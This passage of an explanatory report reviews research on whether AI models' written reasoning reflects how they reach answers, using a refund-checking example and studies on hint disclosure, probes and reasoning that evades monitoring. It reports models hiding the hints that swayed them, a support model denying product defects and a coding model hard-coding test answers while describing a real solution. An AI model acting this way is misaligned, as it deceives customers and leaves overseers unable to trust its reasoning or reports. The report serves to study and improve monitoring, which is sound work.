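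The shop could run the same test by adding a colleague's note, "I'd approve this one", to 100 requests that the model has refused. Suppose the model now approves 30 of them and mentions the note in 10 of those 30. Some of the approvals may be chance, so the shop should also rerun the 100 requests without the note. If the model approves 5 anyway, the note probably caused about 25 of the 30 approvals, and the model disclosed its influence in at most 10 of those 25, or 40%.

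Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer placed in the question's metadata, and similarly allowed for chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models mentioned the hints less often on the doctoral-level questions of GPQA than on the easier MMLU, although copying a hinted answer is no harder when the question is difficult.

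Newer models do not necessarily disclose more. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its own misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did. This is a different measure from the share of planted hints a model mentions, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

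Written reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. The hint might prompt the model to re-examine the question and find a valid argument for the answer. Or the model might leave the hint out because the user has just written it. Brevity is a weaker explanation, because in the Anthropic tests the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

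After reading the note "I'd approve this one", one model might write "34 days since purchase" and recommend approval without explaining why. Another might write "24 days since purchase", which would make the approval fit the policy. Neither mentions the note, but the difference matters to the shop because the second model gives staff a false fact.

An evaluator can separate these cases by checking each written step against the order record. The evaluator can then give the model the same reasoning without the note and ask for a recommendation. If the model no longer approves, the note was contributing something missing from the written reasoning.

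Hint tests have two other weaknesses. They only reveal influences the evaluator planted, so a model that passes may still be swayed by the customer's tone or the brand of the headphones. A model may also mention a note without relying on it.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues introduced the other main group of tests in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They left the question alone and changed the model's own chain of thought. Applied to the headphones, their four changes would work like this:

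| Change to the reasoning | If the recommendation changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it before the line about the date | The missing text mattered | The model had already settled on an answer, or did the rest without writing |
| Replace 34 days with 12 | The model used the number | The model ignored the number, or noticed the error and used the right one |
| Have another model reword it | The exact wording mattered, or the rewording lost a detail | The exact wording did not matter |
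| Replace it with a row of dots | The content mattered, or the dots confused the model | The model did not need the content |

The model relied heavily on its written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Rewording the reasoning did little harm, which suggests that the exact wording carried no hidden useful information. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not reproduce its benefit, in line with the earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning, plausibly because they can more often find the answer without the written reasoning.

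The error test needs the most care. If the order record is still in the input, a good model may detect that 12 contradicts it and continue with 34. Its recommendation will then stay the same even though it processed the erroneous line closely. An evaluator should therefore let the model continue writing after the error and check that text as well as the final answer.

Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' finer version of the cutting test. They stopped each chain of thought at successive points, had the model finish it several times from each point, and looked for passages that shifted the probability of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote at least one such passage in 41.9% of its chains of thought on GPQA. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B did so in 15.0% of its chains on a set of ethical judgements, and in 24.0% when the prompt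 nudged it towards one answer.

In more than half of these chains of thought, the test found no single passage that moved the answer much. Some of these chains can still affect the answer, since many small steps can add up to a large effect and the test counts only shifts established with 95% probability. The gap between science and ethics fits the variation between tasks in the 2023 results, but the use of two different models makes this difference hard to interpret.

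The editing tests measure how much the answer depends on the text, so a chain of thought can pass them and still fail a hint test, which measures whether the text leaves out something else that shaped the answer. Suppose the colleague's note leads the model to write "24 days", and the 24 then leads it to approve. Changing 24 to 34 would change the recommendation, which shows that the answer depends on that line. But the reasoning doesn't show why the model wrote 24.

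### When a task is too hard to do without writing

A written step is more likely to be genuine if the model could not have reached the answer without it. Korbak and colleagues partly base their case for reading models' reasoning on this idea. A sufficiently hard task requires a long series of dependent steps that has to pass through the written text, so part of the computation must be in the chain of thought. They call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to think out loud, where the model writes its reasoning from habit and could manage without it.

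Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. The text must contain some of the reasoning, but the model may do other relevant reasoning without writing it down. A model could in principle use words in a way that people can't decode, although models learn from human writing and so far tend to use language much as people do. The usual faithfulness tests also don't show whether a model needs its written steps (necessity) or currently relies on them only because training made it a habit (propensity).

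An evaluator can estimate the necessity directly:

need for writing = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy when the model must answer at once

Ariel and colleagues measured a figure of this kind, 16.0 points, when they prevented their most accurate model from reasoning in writing. The same idea can make hint tests more informative. If a hint is a coded message that the model can't decode without writing, the decoding has to appear in the text. In experiments with hints that hard, models have nearly always written out the decoding steps.

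Most refund checks are at the other extreme, where the model hardly needs written reasoning. If a model compares 100 purchase dates with the 30-day limit and gets 99 right when it answers immediately and all 100 right when it writes out its reasoning first, writing improves its accuracy by only one percentage point. The model could decide to refuse a refund first and fill in "days since purchase: 34" afterwards, and the line would look the same. The argument from necessity therefore gives the shop no reason to trust that line.

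Even the most capable model has to look up the purchase date in the order system, but once the date is in its input, the model may not need to write anything down.

### What models now solve without writing

The range of tasks that require written reasoning has shrunk quickly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their report is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release.

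One AISI test measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. Both times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took or how many dependent steps it carried out.

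Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track progress at this stage with perplexity, which comes from the probability that the model assigns to text it has not seen before:

perplexity = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that a model gets better at reasoning without written steps as its perplexity falls, that is, as it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Some changes to its architecture have the same effect. The researchers therefore expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reaches the same conclusion from a collection of evidence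 and describes the link as strong and consistent.

This may also explain why Korbak and colleagues made their argument when they did, in July 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity OpenAI published for its models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The argument appeared during this period, when most of the progress came from training models to reason at length in writing. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. The figures need some caution, because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and a change in how the models split text into tokens can affect the comparison.

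Korbak and colleagues warned that new architectures might remove the need to write reasoning down. A looped transformer, for example, sends its results through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can perform more sequential steps without writing any text. With four passes, a model with L layers has the serial depth of one with 4L layers. The technology publication The Information has reported that GPT-6 Astra has this design, as draganover notes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers had noticed Astra doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

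A looped transformer with a fixed number of loops has a fixed depth, so it would still fail on a long enough list of cup swaps. Smaller and older models presumably need writing for much easier problems than Astra does. Models also still write out much of their reasoning when they don't need to. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally does this. But a model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing out its reasoning can certainly subtract a voucher and a restocking fee from a sale price. A leading model probably no longer needs to write out even the shop's most complicated refund calculation.

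### Summaries in place of the raw reasoning

Most of these tests require the model's full chain of thought, which the companies behind leading models often withhold. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a model-written summary. Anthropic has also returned summaries of its models' thinking since Claude 4.

A summary adds another stage at which information can be lost. If it omits the colleague's note, the model may have left the note out of its reasoning, or the summariser may have dropped it as a detail. A summary may also read more smoothly than the original, with fewer of the doubts and reversals that Yoon and colleagues found important for calibration. Users can't edit the raw reasoning through a summary, so they can't run the cutting and error tests.

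Findings about raw reasoning therefore may not apply to the summaries customers see. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is more informative. But a summary is short by design, and its readers can't tell what it left out.

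Korbak and colleagues worry that showing users the full raw text would put companies under pressure to train it to look harmless, which would make it a worse guide to what the model is doing. They don't recommend for or against showing it.

The shop's form is part of the reply, so staff can read all of it. But a reasoning model may have reached its recommendation in hidden reasoning before it wrote the first field. The form could then be a report of a decision already made, even though it lists the findings before the recommendation.

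The shop can still learn a lot by changing the inputs. For example, it can edit the purchase date in a test copy of the order system, which works on any model and needs no access to hidden text. This test can't show whether the written line affected the answer, but for a refund decision, it matters more that the answer depends on the right fact than that the model used that fact in its written reasoning. The planted note also works on any model, since it needs only the prompt and the reply.

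### Training the reasoning to be informative

If models no longer have to write their reasoning down, developers may need to train them to do it anyway. Many of the experts interviewed for AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) saw training for oversight as a possible way to keep models writing out their reasoning as the need to do so fades.

Anwar and colleagues tested a way to do this. For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output o. It then receives a reward for each pair:

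rewardᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log of the average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n chains]

The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the others. Suppose the model writes four chains of thought about the headphones and one ends in "Refuse". If "Refuse" has a probability of 0.9 after two of the chains, including its own, and 0.1 after the other two, the average is 0.5. The reward for that one-word output is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after all four, the reasoning made no difference and the reward is zero.

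Averaged over many cases, this reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much a reader can learn about the output from the reasoning beyond what the prompt already reveals. Training concentrates on the least informative 75% of chains of thought. It also penalises the model for changing which output follows from a given text, because otherwise the model could score well by developing a private code.

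One experiment started with a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. It denied the defect in 55.6% of its replies about faulty products, and a second model that read its reasoning recognised 39.5% of those denials as deceptive. After the training, denials fell to 24.5% of replies, and the second model recognised 93.1% of them as deceptive. The model disclosed the defect 74.6% of the time, up from 17.3%.

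In another experiment, a small coding model had learned to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Its reasoning often described a general solution, while its program just contained the expected test answers. After the training, its reasoning more often described what the program actually did, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Rewarding the model for longer reasoning, regardless of content, brought the share to only 26.5%.

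The researchers then had the original and trained models each write programs from the other's reasoning. Most of the improvement came from the trained model's reasoning. The original model wrote better programs when it continued from that reasoning, while changing which model turned the reasoning into code made little difference. This is unusually direct evidence that written reasoning can drive an output.

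Both of these models began with badly damaged reasoning, and the effects on ordinary models were smaller. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought with at least one passage that moved the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while their average length grew from 71 sentences to 115. On three sets of harmful requests, the training made it easier to predict from a model's reasoning whether its reply would be safe, but cutting the reasoning short had no greater effect on the replies than before. Predictions seem to have improved because the reasoning matched the model's behaviour more closely, with fewer cases where the model planned to comply but then did not.

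This method requires retraining, so a shop can't apply it to a commercial model. Anwar and colleagues did not test it on a current leading model or establish whether the gains would last through further training.

The reward also has a gap when the prompt contains a hint, such as a colleague's note. It measures only what the reasoning adds to the prompt, and the note is part of the prompt. If the note alone makes the model approve every time, "Approve" is equally likely after every chain of thought, so the reward is zero whether or not the model writes that it followed the note.

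## Measuring when the answer forms inside the model

Changing a model's input or its written steps can show what its answer depends on, but not when that answer formed. With open-weight models, researchers can track this by examining the model's internal state at each written step.

### Reading an answer before the model gives it

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, known as activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these activations, here the model's final answer. Researchers train it on activations recorded from many replies, each paired with that reply's final answer. If the probe can then predict the model's answers to new questions from activations recorded halfway through its reasoning, those activations already contain information about the answer.

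The logit lens, which needs no training, gives a rough idea of the token a model would pick if it stopped at an earlier layer. A model converts its last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the earlier layer's activations.

In forced early answering, researchers cut off the reasoning after some step, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and read the probability of each answer. This method doesn't use activations.

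Repeating any of these measurements after every written step traces how the answer forms. For the headphones, the probability of "refuse" might follow either of these patterns:

| Written so far | Answer forms along the way | Answer forms at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 97% |
| Purchase date: 2 October | 55% | 97% |
| Days since purchase: 34 | 96% | 98% |
| Condition: light scratches | 95% | 98% |
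| Earlier refund: none | 96% | 98% |

The two replies could be identical, even though the day count determined the answer in the first case and the answer had formed before the model wrote any of the lines in the second.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures both whether a model would answer correctly if forced to answer at a given point in its reasoning, and whether it would still be correct at every later point. For example, if the correct answer is to refuse, a model that would refuse after the first line, approve after the second and refuse again after the third had the right answer early but settled on it late.

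### Easy recall and hard science questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied a probe and forced early answering to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, they had a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and name the answer it was heading for, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, where most need only recall, and from GPQA Diamond, where most need multistep reasoning.

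On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the model's final answer well from the start, long before Gemini could tell it from the text. On GPQA, they started much lower and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The researchers summarised the difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose along the text. A value near zero means that the two rose together, so the text kept pace with the activations:

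| | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Part of the gap may also come from instructing Gemini to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early.

One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

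Boppana and colleagues then looked at whether written moments of doubt are genuine. Gemini marked each step where DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself, had a sudden insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. In 215 of 522 MMLU replies, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. About 2.0% of the steps in those replies were moments of doubt or insight, compared with 4.5% in the others. The abstract says such moments occur "almost exclusively" in replies with large shifts in belief, which overstates a roughly twofold difference.

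Written reconsideration did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction either. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA. With GPT-OSS, the written doubt tended to come before the shift. A "wait" in the text therefore suggests that the model was uncertain about the question, but it doesn't show that the model's answer was changing at that line.

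If the answer forms early, the rest of the reasoning may be unnecessary. The abstract reports that stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond at similar accuracy. The main text gives different figures for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

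### The sentence that settles the answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three smaller open models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. Confidence usually rose suddenly rather than gradually. For GPT-OSS-20B on one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary.

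Gemma 4 reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Model family mattered more than task difficulty. This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, but Scalena and colleagues had excluded replies in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Answers form earliest in those cases, so excluding them would hide much of the effect of difficulty.

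To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, they added small random amounts to some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems and forced a new answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, altered before the boundary | Same answer, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but altering half the numbers in the later text still changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model also had more to help it recover from errors in the later text, because the correct earlier reasoning stayed in place. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, including any check that might have caught the error.

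They also trained a probe to detect the boundary as the model writes, so that software could stop the reasoning there. The abstract reports cuts of up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. That figure comes from Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B. On the mathematics problems, Gemma's probe fired too early in 16% of replies and never fired in 25%. For GPT-OSS-20B on the same problems, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, early stopping lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6%.

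### When a probe reads the next word

A probe can appear to detect a decision when it has only detected the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer.

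For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, little better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. A model handling refunds might write "Approval would break the 30-day rule" before refusing. A probe that read the activations just before "Approval" could detect that upcoming word, and its output would be wrongly taken as the model's recommendation.

The problem does not affect every probe. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with reasoning on, using a probe that took in all the reasoning so far. In this test, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The setting resembles the one in *Reasoning Theater*, where forced answering also supported the probe's early predictions. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe at once, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

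Results also depend heavily on the kind of probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, a probe that could weigh all the earlier tokens predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers with 88.0% accuracy, while one that read a single token reached 31.9%. A probe's failure to predict the answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has not settled on one.

Some decisions seem to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that had to choose between acting and abstaining. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was no better than a prediction from the text alone. It scored 0.976 at the end, but by then it may have been detecting a conclusion that the model had just written.

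### Steps after the signal has settled

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of the steps a model writes after it appears to have decided on an answer. The researchers used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer in nine open models on seven benchmarks. After each step, they checked whether that probability had passed 30% and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed if both or neither had happened.

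On average, they agreed at 61.9% of steps. Agreement depended heavily on the task. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems.

Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping types. The largest type, which they call "confabulated", made up 58.0% of the total and consisted of steps that hardly changed the internal signal. In one example, the probability of the correct answer passed 80% at the first step, and the model then wrote more than 30 further steps, including "Let me verify by tracing the path".

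The researchers examined 1,704 of these steps and found that the answer the model had settled on never changed. They argue that this shows the steps were empty, because real verification would sometimes have led to a revision. But the group included only steps that moved the signal by less than two percentage points. A check that overturned the answer would have moved the signal much further, so the stability comes largely from how the researchers defined the group.

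The signal also tracks the correct answer, not the one the model favours. Suppose the correct answer is to refuse a refund, but the model first leans towards a full refund and then, after reading the inspection note, towards a partial one. The probability of "refuse" could stay near zero throughout, so the step would appear to have no effect even though it changed the recommendation.

A text-replacement test gives better evidence because it measures accuracy rather than the signal used to define the steps. In each of 1,733 replies, Li and colleagues replaced one flat step with text of the same length from a flat step in another problem, left the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and had the model give its final answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The same replacement lowered accuracy by 2.0 points at a nearby step and 2.1 at a random one.

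So the models rarely needed the text of the flat steps. But the other steps mattered only slightly more, and the difference of about two points is barely statistically significant. On one set of logic problems, however, replacing a flat step caused a drop of 8.8 points. Replacing a single step can also understate its importance if another step repeats the same finding. If a refund model writes "34 days" in two places, replacing one may have no effect, but replacing both would change the recommendation.

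### Altering one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that partly deals with such repetition. To score a step, they first force an answer with the step as the model wrote it, then again with its numbers changed by one to three. (If the step has no numbers, they delete it.) They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Each comparison measures how much the step changes the probability of the model's original answer:

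score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose the refund model counts 34 days and then rechecks by adding 30 days to the purchase date. If the earlier lines are intact, altering the recheck might lower the probability of "refuse" from 0.98 to 0.97, a change of 0.01. If the earlier count is wrong, the same alteration might lower it from 0.60 to 0.20, a change of 0.40. The score would be the average of the two changes, 0.205, whereas the first change alone would make the recheck look useless.

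Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In an older 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on harder problems, only 6.4% of steps were very influential, scoring above 0.3.

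Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one reply, the model calculated the side of an octagon as about 4.14 inches, wrote that it would compute this more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every step of the recheck scored below 0.005. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

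The researchers then tried to make models use checks they had ignored. They subtracted the average activations at decorative steps from the average at very influential steps to get a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to a step's activations is a form of steering, a way to change a model's behaviour without changing its text or weights.

They applied steering to cases where earlier steps contained altered numbers and a later self-check was correct, but the model still gave a wrong answer. At the best layer, steering corrected about 51% of these answers. It also increased the model's attention to the steered steps by an average of 193%. A model can therefore fail to use a correct check in its own text, and someone reading the reply would not be able to tell.

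In a related test on cases where Qwen-2.5 had ignored an altered step, steering made it follow the step 49.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a random direction. These figures also come from the best-performing layer, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Telling a confirmation from a decoration

A check may be real even if it doesn't change the answer. Suppose the model correctly counts 34 days, works out that the last day for a refund was 1 November, and still refuses. The probability of "refuse" stays at 98%, as it should if the check worked and found no error, but it would also stay there if the model had written the second calculation by rote and would have refused whatever date came out.

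Counting how often checks change an answer can't separate checks that confirm a correct result from those that miss a real error. Long and colleagues, for example, found many rechecks that changed nothing, but put both kinds in the same category.

The same problem affects attempts to train such steps away. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, trained a probe to recognise text written after a model could first give the correct answer, then withheld the reward from replies with too much of it. On programming problems, the share of flagged replies fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. The trained model solved 24 of 131 test problems, compared with 28 for a model trained without the filter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the probe's labels did not distinguish useful checks from padding once the model could answer correctly, so the training could discourage both.

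A real check should find a planted error and change the answer, while a decorative one should let the error through. The second half of Zhao and colleagues' score comes close to this test, but it uses a check that the model wrote before the error was planted and then forces an immediate answer. A fairer test plants the error first and then lets the model write its check.

In a similar experiment, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four small open models and let them continue. In one case, the error led the model to conclude $20 in its reasoning, but it then gave the correct final answer of $18.

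On school mathematics problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer without correcting the error in their written reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it in writing in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error in writing in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer without a written correction in another 20.1%. An evaluator who looked only at final answers would have assumed that the written reasoning contained many corrections that it did not.

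Phan and colleagues believe the models detect the error internally. The models might instead have solved the problem again from scratch when writing the final answer, so the researchers repeated the test with the question hidden. The pattern persisted, but the reasoning may have repeated enough of the question for the models to solve it again.

Passing this test doesn't show that a model will catch its own mistakes. On unaltered school problems, the smallest DeepSeek model's reasoning reached a wrong result in 17.5% of replies, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those replies.

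For the refund gate, an evaluator could change "34 days since purchase" to "24 days" and let the model write its check and recommendation. The two dates must stay in the prompt so that the check has something to find. There are four possible results:

| Written check | Recommendation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects 24 to 34 | Refuse | The check worked |
| Corrects 24 to 34 | Approve | The model found the error but did not use the correction |
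| Accepts 24 | Approve | The check failed |
| Accepts 24 | Refuse | The model reached the right recommendation without the written check |

The evaluator should also run the same requests without the check line. If the model refuses 80 of 100 altered requests with the line and 75 without it, the line accounts for only about five of the refusals. The evaluator should also include some unaltered requests to see how often the check leads the model to change a correct count.

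This test works on a commercial model if the shop splits the form into two calls. The model fills in the findings in the first call, the shop's software changes the day count, and the model completes the form in the second. Because the altered findings are now part of the input, the model may catch more errors than it would in its own reply, as models did in Tsui's tests. If the check line still makes little difference, the shop can drop it.
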